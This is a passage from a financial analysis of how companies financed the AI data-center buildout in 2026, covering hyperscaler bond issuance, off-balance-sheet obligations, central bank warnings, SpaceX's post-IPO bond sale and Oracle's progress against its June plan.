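| Nvidia | $25 billion | All in June |

Alphabet and Oracle together issued nearly $60 billion of debt in February, according to Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026). Oracle issued $25 billion of that, which leaves nearly $35 billion for Alphabet. Alphabet also announced an $85 billion fundraising shortly before June 10, ANI (2026) reported.

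The amounts in the table are probably too low. The four cloud companies' bonds add up to $168 billion, while EconoTimes gives $228 billion to $296 billion for those four plus Microsoft. Bonds in euros and other currencies may explain part of the gap. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion for data centers between October 29 and November 5.

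At the other extreme, The Next Web's *SpaceX taps the bond market for the first time to fund AI* says Alphabet and Amazon raised more than $300 billion between November 2025 and June 2026. That total cannot be bonds alone, because it is more than the highest estimate for all five companies through November.

This borrowing far exceeded what investors had expected at the start of the year. The five companies sold about $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Early forecasts for 2026 were only $130 billion to $150 billion after repayments, according to Gillum (2026) in *AI's New Frontier*.

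The larger companies pay much less interest than Oracle. In August, Ranganathan put the yields on Alphabet and Amazon bonds at 2.5% to 3.5%, while Oracle's bonds yielded 7% to 8%. This comparison exaggerates the difference in risk. US government bonds yielded more than 4% in June, so the low figures are probably for bonds in euros or another currency with lower interest rates. The gap in the price of default insurance, about 1.35 percentage points at that time, is a better measure of that difference.

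The heavy supply of debt has nevertheless made borrowing more expensive for technology companies in general. *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* (Jackson and Liu, 2026) reports that they used to pay less than the average investment-grade company but were paying more by May.

### Why companies with plenty of cash borrowed

The hyperscalers paid for most of the early AI boom out of their own profits. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited estimates that companies had invested $500 billion to $600 billion from 2023 to early 2026, a significant part of it from the hyperscalers' own money.

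Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on long-lived assets in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expected them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined cash from operations for the first time.

The spending plans below are those that Fortune reported in October, except for Oracle's. The quarterly figures, in billions of dollars, are from Moltzen and cover July to September for Amazon and Alphabet and June to August for Oracle:

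| | Capital spending in 2026 | Cash from operations minus capital spending, one quarter | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 220 | 42.4 − 77.3 = −34.9 | Below 1 |
| Alphabet | Up to 205 | −9.1 | Below 1 |
| Microsoft | About 170 | – | Below 1 |
| Meta | Up to 145 | – | Below 1 |
| Oracle | 90 to 95 (fiscal year 2027) | 23.1 − 28.5 = −5.4 | 4.3 |

That autumn, Amazon spent $1.82 for every dollar its operations brought in, and Oracle spent $1.23. Oracle's figure looks unusually low because its operations brought in almost three quarters as much cash as in all of fiscal year 2026, probably helped by large customer prepayments. Over fiscal year 2026, Oracle spent $1.74 for every dollar, still slightly less than Amazon's $1.82.

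Lenders worry less about Amazon because it started with little debt for its size. If every quarter looked like this one and Amazon borrowed the whole difference, its debt would grow by about $140 billion a year, or 0.8 times its yearly cash from operations. Oracle's debt in May was about four times its yearly cash from operations. Amazon would need roughly four years to reach that ratio, or longer if its cash flow grew.

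Since late 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion, according to 中财网. That is $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA, still far below Oracle's ratio of 4.3. The same article forecasts that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year until 2029 and that free cash flow will be lowest in 2027, at minus $200 billion.

EBITDA makes companies that own a lot of chips look financially stronger than they are, because it leaves out depreciation. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computers and network equipment. A company has to replace that equipment after some years, using the same earnings that pay its debt.

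Chip companies have less need to borrow than data-center builders. A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that chip companies were paying for their expansion themselves, while data-center builders were investing almost as much cash as their operations generated, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). The paper's data end in early 2026, before Nvidia sold its $25 billion of bonds.

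### Loans to weaker companies

The hyperscalers have about $520 billion of their own bonds outstanding, according to an estimate published by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Other companies, often with worse credit ratings, also borrow to build data centers and rent them out.

Some companies borrowed by selling junk bonds. By the end of April, issuers had sold $26.6 billion of these for AI infrastructure in the United States, more than twice the total for 2025. Meridian, a joint venture, made the largest sale, raising $5.7 billion for two data centers in Indiana, according to *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026), by the law firm White & Case. Investors wanted more than three times as many bonds as Meridian was selling. Technology companies made up about a quarter of all US junk-bond sales in the first half of the year, according to the firm's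 *US AI-linked issuance brightens in divergent global high yield picture* (2026).

Other developers borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. These loans rarely trade, so outsiders know little about their size or price. Developers can also bundle the rent from several data centers and sell investors the right to receive it. Morgan Stanley expected sales of these securities to grow by almost 50% in 2026, to more than $30 billion, according to Cambridge Associates.

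A developer can borrow much more if a strong company promises to pay. Meta, for example, rents a campus in Louisiana and has promised that the buildings will keep a minimum value. If they are worth less when the lease ends, Meta may have to compensate their owners. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from Meta's filings that the debt does not appear on its balance sheet, and that Meta has recorded no liability for the promise because it considers a payment improbable.

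In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia may have to pay if OpenAI goes bankrupt or stops paying, though the maximum falls over 20 years. Because Nvidia also sells chips for AI data centers, it could lose sales and have to pay the guarantee at the same time if OpenAI failed.

Some companies sell new shares instead of borrowing, as in Oracle's $20 billion share sale and SpaceX's $75 billion listing. Infrastructure funds and private equity firms also put their own money into developers' projects. Shareholders' money makes the remaining debt safer because shareholders take losses before lenders do.

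### Who would bear the losses?

Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers hold much of the investment-grade debt. According to Lichtenberg, the riskier debt of data-center developers is held by junk-bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies, which are investment companies that lend mainly to smaller firms.

Many savers lend to AI companies through bond index funds without having chosen to. These funds buy bonds in proportion to how much each company owes, so a company that borrows more takes up a larger part of the fund. The Fed found that debt tied to advanced computing made up about 31% of bonds issued by nonfinancial investment-grade companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

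The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This includes their dealings with large technology companies, developers, private credit funds and electric utilities, so much of it would be safe even if many data centers failed. But if a developer failed, banks could lose money both on their loans to it and on their loans to private credit funds that had lent to it.

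### Central banks grew more worried

Officials were fairly calm at the start of the year. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, rated the risks to the financial system as moderate but warned that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. According to *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026), minutes of the Fed's January meeting showed that its staff were more concerned about high share prices than about technology companies' debt.

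By November, the Fed had added a section on data-center borrowing to its financial stability report. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of obligations that Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle did not record as debt. More than $1 trillion of this was for leases that had not begun, and the rest was for purchase contracts and guarantees.

Cape Fear Advisors, a small advisory firm, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings for dates around the end of June:

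| Obligation | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | 1,140 | 36% |
| Purchase and supply contracts | 1,930 | 61% |
| Guarantees for other companies | 115 | 4% |

The $3 trillion is therefore mostly what the companies expect to pay for buildings and supplies over many years. It also includes spending that has little to do with AI, since Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts covers content as well as supplies and energy. The guarantees do not yet include Nvidia's $105 billion, which would nearly double them. Oracle again stands out, with $260 billion of the leases, or 23%, compared with $329 billion for Microsoft, a far larger company.

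The Fed cautioned that the $3 trillion is not comparable with debt, because it adds up payments over decades without discounting them. The Fed was more worried about how the obligations connect strong companies with weak ones. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that investors may sell more heavily in a panic because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

The Fed also asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system. In the autumn, 87% of them named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Their answers also covered share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks, so the increase doesn't reflect worries about debt alone.

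The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' possible exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt. This is consistent with the Fed's numbers, in which Barr expected the seven companies to have more than $800 billion of ordinary debt by the end of the year. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made it easier for trouble to spread. It also found that the UK financial system had coped well with the year's market swings.

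European banks appear less exposed than American ones. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, wrote in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that a fall in AI investments would not directly hit them hard. It could still affect them through investment funds and other firms they deal with.

### Is it safer than earlier booms?

Some officials and investors think the borrowing is manageable because very profitable companies are doing most of it. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in August that he did not see a bubble and was "not as worried" about the debt for that reason, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). In June, the investment firm Algebris called spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft "aggressive but defensible" because they had so little debt when the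 boom began, but it did not extend that judgment to Oracle.

People usually compare AI borrowing to the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed to lay far more cable than customers needed, and many went bankrupt. AI companies have more protection, because hyperscalers often have signed contracts before they build and had enough cash to limit their borrowing until 2026. Most of their bonds run for more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), so they would not have to replace all their debt during a short panic.

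Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, noted that data-center construction was still less than half the size of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP. That may not last, because Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment to average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032. That would be more than half the housing peak and more than any of the earlier US booms in canals, railroads, electricity, highways and telecoms.

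Signed contracts protect lenders only if the customers can pay. About half of Oracle's backlog depends on OpenAI, which still loses money. Some other hyperscalers also have contracts with AI developers, so if one developer failed, several of them could be left with empty data centers at once.

A failed AI project would leave behind less of value than a failed telecom network. Cables can stay in the ground for decades until demand catches up, but about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is for equipment that becomes outdated much sooner. Lenders could recover money from the buildings and their power connections if another company wanted to rent them.

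There is therefore a strong case that the four largest companies' debt is safe, because they could cut their spending and repay it from their other businesses. The case is much weaker for developers with only one or two tenants. Low leverage at Amazon or Microsoft helps these developers only where one of those companies has signed the lease or guaranteed the debt.

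## Why did SpaceX borrow days after a record share sale?

SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds on June 23, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, mainly to repay a $20 billion short-term loan. It had enough cash to repay the loan, but it wanted to keep that cash for AI data centers and expected to need far more. Investors ordered almost three times as many bonds as it sold, though they demanded higher interest than they did from similarly rated companies. By late November, investors were pricing both SpaceX's and Oracle's debt like junk bonds.

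### Debt from Twitter and xAI

Most of the debt SpaceX refinanced came from the social network X and the AI company xAI, not from its rocket business or its satellite internet service, Starlink. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, bought X, then called Twitter, in 2022 and left it with about $12.5 billion of debt. His company xAI bought X in March 2025 and borrowed another $5 billion three months later, some of it at about 12% interest. SpaceX took on both companies' debts when it bought xAI in February 2026.

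In March, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley lent SpaceX $20 billion. SpaceX used the money to pay off $17.5 billion of junk-rated debt with interest rates as high as 12.5%. The new loan's interest rate was 4.58%, which roughly halved the yearly interest bill, to about $900 million, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*.

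This was a bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a company's needs until it can arrange lasting funding. Companies often take one before a merger or a share sale. Wang and French (2026) reported in *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* that SpaceX's loan ran for 18 months, with two possible three-month extensions. The loan also meant that SpaceX could have delayed its listing if the stock market had turned bad.

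| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | SpaceX buys xAI |
| March | Five banks provide the $20 billion bridge loan, due in September 2027 |
| June 12 | SpaceX's shares begin trading after a $75 billion sale at $135 each |
| June 15 | The sale closes at about $86 billion, because the banks used their option to buy more shares |
| June 18 | Three agencies publish investment-grade ratings, and news reports say a bond sale of at least $20 billion is coming |
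| June 22 | SpaceX launches the bond sale |
| June 23 | SpaceX sets the interest rates and the final size, $25 billion |

The exact proceeds of the share sale were $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

### Why not repay the loan in cash?

On June 19, SpaceX had $100.8 billion in cash and similar assets, five times the size of the loan. It could not wait until 2027 to deal with the loan, because the terms might require SpaceX to repay it from the share sale's proceeds if it had not found other funding within six months, by mid-December.

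If SpaceX had repaid in cash, it would have had $80.8 billion left. But it had committed to keep at least $25 billion on hand, which the rating agencies counted in its favor, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That would have left about $56 billion to spend. A KeyBanc Capital Markets analyst expected free cash flow of minus $28 billion in 2026, Axios reported. At that rate, the $56 billion would have lasted two years. With the bonds, SpaceX had about $81 billion to spend, enough for almost three.

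Before the listing, SpaceX executives told investors that the company would raise future money by borrowing, not by selling more shares, according to Quartz. A company that expects to borrow for years benefits from having bonds in the market early, because investors can see how they trade. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at CreditSights, made this argument, saying "the sooner the better," in Mahoning Matters' *SpaceX preparing AI bond offering*.

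SpaceX sold bonds of five lengths, which SpaceX (2026) listed in its pricing release. The last column gives what Oracle paid for loans of about the same length in February:

| Due | Amount | Interest rate | Percentage points above US government bonds | Oracle's rate, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.35% | About 1.06 | 4.95% |
| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.65% | – | 5.35% |
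| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | 1.40 | 5.70% |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.60% | – | 6.55% |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.65% | 1.75 | 6.70% |

The average rate is 5.86%, so SpaceX pays about $1.46 billion a year on these bonds. On the $20 billion that replaced the bridge loan, it pays about $255 million a year more than before. A fairer comparison is with repaying the loan in cash. By that measure, borrowing would cost about $370 million a year, after subtracting the interest SpaceX would earn on the $20 billion it kept, assuming a 4% rate. In return, SpaceX does not have to repay any of the money before 2031, even if lenders become less willing to fund AI.

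### What bond investors thought

Orders for the bonds peaked at almost $90 billion. *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*, by the banks' law firm, Davis Polk, describes the sale as the largest first sale of investment-grade bonds ever. Only large institutions and investors outside the United States could buy the bonds, so the sale was "public" only in a loose sense.

Demand for the bonds was weaker than peak orders suggest. The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* put peak orders at more than four times the $20 billion SpaceX first sought. By the time SpaceX set the final terms, orders had dropped to $73 billion and the sale had grown to $25 billion, so orders were 2.9 times the size of the sale. The average for investment-grade sales in 2026 was about four times, according to Treasury & Risk (2026).

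Buyers also wanted extra interest. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten-year bonds paid about 0.4 percentage points more than the average for companies rated in the BBB range, and about half a point more than those of Intel, a chipmaker with similar ratings. The bonds due in 2031 were the most popular, probably because their buyers depend least on how SpaceX's plans turn out.

Grant Nachman, who runs Shorecliff Asset Management, explained the caution by saying, "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't." SpaceX hopes to put data centers in orbit. If it succeeds, its shares could rise many times over, but a bondholder will still get 5.875% a year. If it fails, shareholders and bondholders could both lose money. Bond investors also knew that SpaceX would soon borrow more, so they had little reason to hurry.

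### How a company with losses got good ratings

Moody's rated SpaceX Baa1 and Fitch rated it BBB+, both three notches above junk. S&P rated it BBB, one notch lower. Moody's first rating of Nvidia, almost a decade earlier, was also Baa1, but the chip designer had by then been public for 16 years, owed little and had free cash flow of more than $1 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). SpaceX had been public for six days and had free cash flow of minus $14.1 billion in 2025.

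The results for 2025 in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for the share sale, help explain the ratings. They include xAI for the whole year, although SpaceX bought it later:

| Billions of dollars, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 11.4 | +4.4 |
| Rockets | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| AI, including X | 3.2 | −6.4 |
| **Total** | **18.7** | **−2.6** |

Interest, taxes and other items brought the net loss to $4.9 billion. The rocket business lost money because SpaceX spent $3.0 billion developing Starship, its next large rocket.

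The agencies gave most weight to Starlink. It brought in most of SpaceX's revenue and earnings, so Moody's rated the whole company using its method for telecom companies. Starlink had about 12 million subscribers who paid regularly, much like customers of Oracle's older software business. Without AI, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025, 2.6 times the yearly interest on the new bonds.

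The rating agencies also cited SpaceX's hold on the launch business. Fitch noted that the company has carried more than 80% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide since 2023 (Mealha, 2026, *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high*). Moody's pointed to SpaceX's strategic value to the US government, which would struggle to replace it. Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Moneywise. That income is steady, but it could shrink if Musk fell out with the government.

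The third support was cash. SpaceX had far more cash than debt after the share sale, so it could keep paying interest for years while its AI business lost money. The agencies treated the AI spending as optional, and Fitch expects SpaceX to postpone some of it if the company cannot raise money.

That assumption is open to doubt. SpaceX has agreed to supply about $75 billion of computing power to Google and Anthropic, and it can't postpone the data centers for those contracts without losing the revenue. Moody's counted these contracts as a strength. But about $45 billion of the total comes from Anthropic, and Musk wrote before the listing that either side could cancel that deal with 90 days' notice. Musk also decides whether SpaceX slows down, since he controls the votes, and Moody's named the company's reliance on him as a risk.

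### How much might SpaceX borrow?

S&P expects SpaceX's free cash flow to stay negative until 2030 and its borrowing to reach $132 billion in 2028. At June's average rate, interest on that would be $7.7 billion a year, twice what the rocket and satellite businesses earned together in 2025. SpaceX could afford this only if Starlink kept growing fast or the AI business became profitable.

Timothy Horan, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer, projects that SpaceX's debt minus its cash will exceed $400 billion by 2031, The Next Web reported. Interest on $400 billion at the same rate would be $23 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

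To get from S&P's figure to Horan's, SpaceX would have to borrow about $90 billion a year from 2029 to 2031. Mahoning Matters instead cites analysts' estimates of about $30 billion in free cash flow in 2030. These forecasts are too far apart to combine. They probably differ mainly in how many data centers they assume SpaceX will build, and nobody outside the company knows that number. If Horan is right, the June ratings were too high, unless earnings grow as fast as the debt.

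### SpaceX and Oracle in June 2026

Oracle and SpaceX went to investors for AI money within two weeks of each other:

| | Oracle | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities | $31.9 billion (May 31) | $100.8 billion (June 19) |
| Debt | $129.5 billion (May 31) | $29.1 billion (March 31) |
| Free cash flow | −$23.7 billion (fiscal year 2026) | −$14.1 billion (2025) |
| Ratings from Moody's, Fitch and S&P | Baa2, BBB, BBB | Baa1, BBB+, BBB |
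| Size and purpose | About $40 billion of debt and equity, mainly for new data centers | $25 billion of bonds, $20 billion of it to repay a loan |
| Response | Shares fell 8.5% on June 11 | $73 billion of final orders for the bonds |

The last row makes the contrast look sharper than it was, because it compares Oracle's shareholders with SpaceX's lenders. SpaceX's shares also fell, by more than 16% on June 22, the day it launched the bond sale. That cut its market value by roughly $400 billion, about eight times what Oracle lost on June 11. (Quartz and The Next Web reported falls of 5% and 8% that day, probably because they published before the close.) In February, lenders had placed record orders for Oracle's bonds.

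The bond sale may not have caused the fall in SpaceX's shares. Investors had known about it since June 18, and the shares had dropped from a peak of $225.60 to $185 by that day's close. Quartz linked part of the decline to the index company MSCI giving SpaceX its lowest score for environmental, social and governance risks.

Lenders still had good reasons to prefer SpaceX. Its bond sale added only about $5 billion to its debt, while Oracle was seeking $40 billion of new money. SpaceX also had less debt relative to its size. After the sale it owed about $34 billion, less than 2% of its market value of around $2 trillion, compared with about 24% for Oracle. To raise $20 billion from shareholders, SpaceX would have to sell new shares worth 1% of its market value, compared with almost 4% for Oracle.

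Investors also reacted differently because Oracle's plans surprised them more than SpaceX's did. Oracle planned to spend at least $22 billion more than analysts expected. SpaceX's spending plans were at least as ambitious for its size, but investors had read about them in the prospectus before they bought shares. The bridge loan also made a SpaceX bond sale likely, and CreditSights had predicted one before the shares began trading, according to another Treasury & Risk (2026) report.

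### The bonds fell within days

By Thursday, June 25, buyers of SpaceX's bonds had lost about $305 million on paper relative to government bonds, or 1.2% of the $25 billion sale. One large dealer's quotes showed that the extra yield over government bonds on the SpaceX bonds due in 2056 had risen by up to 0.28 percentage points since the sale, according to VermögensZentrum's *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation*. A rise of that size lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 3.5 cents on the dollar. Nvidia's bonds due in 2046, also sold in June, had moved by only 0.08 points.

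The shorter bonds held up better. Connect CRE reported that the gap between the five-year bonds and government bonds grew from about 1.06 to 1.12 percentage points. A portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management blamed the bonds' weakness on the fall in SpaceX's shares, the increase in the size of the sale, and uncertainty about how to price such an unusual company.

### Why lenders grew more worried as profits rose

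SpaceX's business then did better than its bonds. In the third quarter, the company made its first operating profit since going public, and its AI revenue, at $7.6 billion, passed Starlink's for the first time since the listing. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributed the growth to renting out computing power, the purchase of the AI coding company Cursor, and xAI's chatbot, Grok. Scott reported net income of $4.4 billion, after a loss of $1.1 billion a year earlier.

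Yet the price of insuring SpaceX's debt reached a record about two weeks later, just after the US midterm elections. Yicai's Chinese report *在科技股引发的信贷下滑中，SpaceX违约风险创历史新高* (2026) said investors feared stricter AI regulation. It also cited warnings that the Democrats' victory could bring more scrutiny of Musk and hinder SpaceX's expected merger with Tesla, his car company.

On November 25, five-year credit default swaps on SpaceX cost 2.96% a year, compared with 3.77% for Oracle. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) cites IFR as saying that both prices implied ratings deep in junk territory. SpaceX still had its investment-grade ratings. With the usual 40% recovery, SpaceX's price would imply a 22% chance of default within five years, though, as with Oracle, that overstates the chance investors expect.

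Much of the November rise was about AI companies in general. Swaps on Alphabet and Nvidia also reached records that week, 东方财富网 reported, although both companies are very profitable. The data-center operator CoreWeave was in far worse shape, with its swaps priced at 13.14%. Robert Cohen of the bond investor DoubleLine, which had earlier warned of an AI bubble, thought AI debt had become cheap enough to buy.

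SpaceX's swaps were only 0.81 percentage points cheaper than Oracle's, a small gap for a company with so much more cash. Lenders probably expected SpaceX to take on more debt. It spent $18.4 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter, and in late October a Yicai headline said Musk was raising $40 billion to buy AI chips, more than the whole June bond sale raised.

SpaceX's cash also fell over the summer, to $93.5 billion at the end of September, even with the $5 billion left over from the bonds. In all, it used about $12 billion. At that pace, it would reach its $25 billion minimum in about a year and a half, and S&P expects it to use cash faster in 2027.

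SpaceX borrowed at a good time. If its bond yields move with its swap price as Oracle's do, it would have paid about 7.5% on new five-year bonds in late November, compared with the 5.35% it pays on those it sold in June. Without the June bond sale, it would have had to accept a rate like that or use $20 billion of its cash by mid-December. Investors who bought the five-year bonds in June lost money on paper, since at a 7.5% yield the bonds would be worth about 92 cents on the dollar.

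## Has Oracle kept to the plan it gave in June?

Oracle has kept to most of its June plan, but it sold new bonds in 2026 after writing that it did not expect to. It beat its forecasts for the first quarter of fiscal year 2027, which ran from June to August 2026. By early November it had also raised the $40 billion it said it needed for the year. Its New Mexico campus may open late.

| Forecast in June 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
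|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue growth of 27% to 29% | 30% |
| First-quarter adjusted earnings of $1.72 to $1.76 a share | $1.92 |
| Almost a gigawatt of new capacity from June to August | 850 megawatts |
| Revenue of $90 billion for the year | Forecast now "at least" $90 billion |
| Adjusted earnings of $8.05 a share for the year | Forecast now $8.10 |
| Capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion for the year | $28.5 billion spent in the first quarter |
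| $20 billion at-the-market share sale | Completed by August 31 |
| About $20 billion of further debt or equity | Sold on November 2, half of it shares |
| No additional debt in calendar year 2026 | $10 billion of bonds sold on November 2 |

### The September results

On September 10, Oracle (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $19.3 billion, about 1% above the middle of its June forecast, which was $19.11 billion according to StockStory's *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Posts Q2 CY2026 Sales In Line With Estimates* (2026). Cloud infrastructure revenue grew 121% from a year earlier to $7.4 billion, $1.6 billion more than in the previous quarter. Total revenue barely rose from the previous quarter because software revenue fell from $6.8 billion to $5.5 billion. Oracle usually sells the most software licenses in the last quarter of its fiscal year.

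Oracle's earnings exceeded its forecast by more than its revenue did. It earned 18 cents a share more than the middle of its first-quarter range but raised its full-year earnings forecast by only five cents, in effect lowering its forecast for the other three quarters by about 13 cents. Oracle may have been cautious, or some profit may have arrived earlier than planned.

Oracle still has the hardest part of its revenue forecast to meet. It expects second-quarter revenue to grow 30% to 34%, from $16.1 billion to about $21 billion. To reach $90 billion for the year, it would then need $49.5 billion between December and May, 36% more than a year earlier. Oracle expects that growth to come from new data centers, so meeting the forecast depends on building them.

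### Customers paid for much of the spending

Oracle's first-quarter free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. Its operations brought in $23.1 billion in cash, almost three times as much as a year earlier, although revenue grew by only $4.4 billion. Customer prepayments probably account for most of the difference.

Oracle left net capital spending out of its September release, but it can be roughly estimated from the cash flow. Operations brought in about $8.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025, before any customer had prepaid for hardware. If operating cash flow without prepayments grew by a third to a half, prepayments came to $11 billion or $12 billion, and net spending was $16 billion to $18 billion. That seems to be on plan, since a quarter of the $70 billion that Oracle planned to fund itself is $17.5 billion.

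Oracle reported spending $28.5 billion in one quarter, more than an even share of the $90 billion to $95 billion it planned for the year. At that rate, it would spend $114 billion in the year. To stay within its range, it has to slow to an average of between $20.5 billion and $22.2 billion a quarter for the other three quarters.

Prepayments should slow too. On this estimate, Oracle received about half of the year's expected $20 billion to $25 billion in the first three months, which leaves $3 billion to $5 billion for each remaining quarter. So cash from operations will probably fall from its September record even if the business keeps growing.

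### The New Mexico campus needs power

The most serious construction problem to become public after June is at Project Jupiter, the campus in Doña Ana County. *Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center* (Duprey, 2026) puts the whole project at $165 billion, about nine times the construction loan that banks have struggled to sell. Oracle plans to power the campus with fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas.

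On August 14, investors learned that the pipeline meant to bring that gas would be finished almost six months late. Oracle's shares fell almost 4% on a day when the S&P 500 fell 0.2%, according to The Motley Fool's *Why Oracle Stock Got Trounced Today* (2026). Rao (2026) wrote in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* that local officials had also delayed some of the permits the project needs for its power.

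Oracle's force majeure notice became public on September 24, and the shares fell about 4% again. Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the contract makes Oracle responsible for securing power. A tenant with that duty would normally bear the cost of late power, but the notice could spare Oracle that cost. KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center* similarly describes the notice as an attempt to avoid possible cost increases.

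The notice would save Oracle little. According to the same person, Oracle pays the project's debt costs and cannot end the lease under any circumstances. Blue Owl, which owns the developer, has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. It earns 9% a year on that money during construction and expects about 11% afterward. A delay under force majeure would keep Blue Owl at the lower rate for longer, but it would still receive the higher rent for the full planned period, starting later. The two-percentage-point difference on $3 billion is about $60 million a year.

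A gigawatt that opened six months late would postpone about $6.7 billion of Oracle's revenue, because OpenAI's contract is worth about $13.3 billion a year for each gigawatt. If Oracle is the one paying the debt costs, it would also owe $585 million in interest over those six months, at 6.5% on the full $18 billion loan.

Oracle said on September 24 that Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule", but it is unclear which schedule it meant. On the June call, Magouyrk had said the first deliveries to the customer were due in the first half of 2027. The September reports gave 2028 as the year Jupiter was planned to come online. Both could be right if the first buildings open in 2027 and the rest in 2028. Otherwise, the schedule had slipped by at least six months before Oracle sent the notice.

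In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to shortages of labor and materials and noted that the size of the projects had not changed. An Oracle spokesperson denied any delay at any site, according to Asianet Newsable. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the disagreement, because Oracle can call a site on schedule after agreeing on a later date with the customer.

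### New and repeated targets in October

At Oracle's investor day in Las Vegas on October 28, Maxson said that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal year 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and exceed $30 billion in fiscal year 2029. Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive in second half* (2026) linked the improvement to lower capital spending.

| Target | New or repeated? | What it mainly depends on |
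|---|---|---|
| Capital spending peaks in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 | New | Oracle turning down projects it would have to fund itself |
| Positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal year 2028 | New | Lower spending and sites that open on time |
| At least $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal year 2029 | New | The same, and customers who pay in full |
| No more than $20 billion of further outside capital through fiscal year 2030 | New | Customers and suppliers covering more of the cost |
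| Revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal year 2030 | Repeated from October 2025 | Contracts that Oracle has yet to sign |
| Adjusted operating margin of at least 40% in fiscal year 2030 | Repeated | The price of computing power |
| Adjusted earnings of at least $21 a share in fiscal year 2030 | Repeated | Revenue, margin and the number of shares |

Oracle (2026) presented the revenue target as growth of more than 35% a year from fiscal year 2026. Its earlier figure of 31% started from fiscal year 2025. Both rates lead to about $225 billion, so the higher rate comes from the later starting point.

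Oracle could also meet its margin target of at least 40% even if its margin fell. Its adjusted operating margin was 44.8% in the quarter to May and about 42.5% in the quarter to August. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* that margins have to expand for the plan to work, but the target doesn't require that.

Investors reacted to the new parts. When Oracle first gave the $225 billion target in October 2025, its shares had their worst day in almost nine months, Fortune (2025) reported. When Oracle repeated the target a year later, they rose 10.7% to $144.54. They had been up more than 12% that afternoon, according to APA's *Oracle beruhigt Anleger mit Cashflow-Prognose* (2026), and 14%, according to Dina's *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (2026). They slipped again after the close.

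### How far would spending have to fall?

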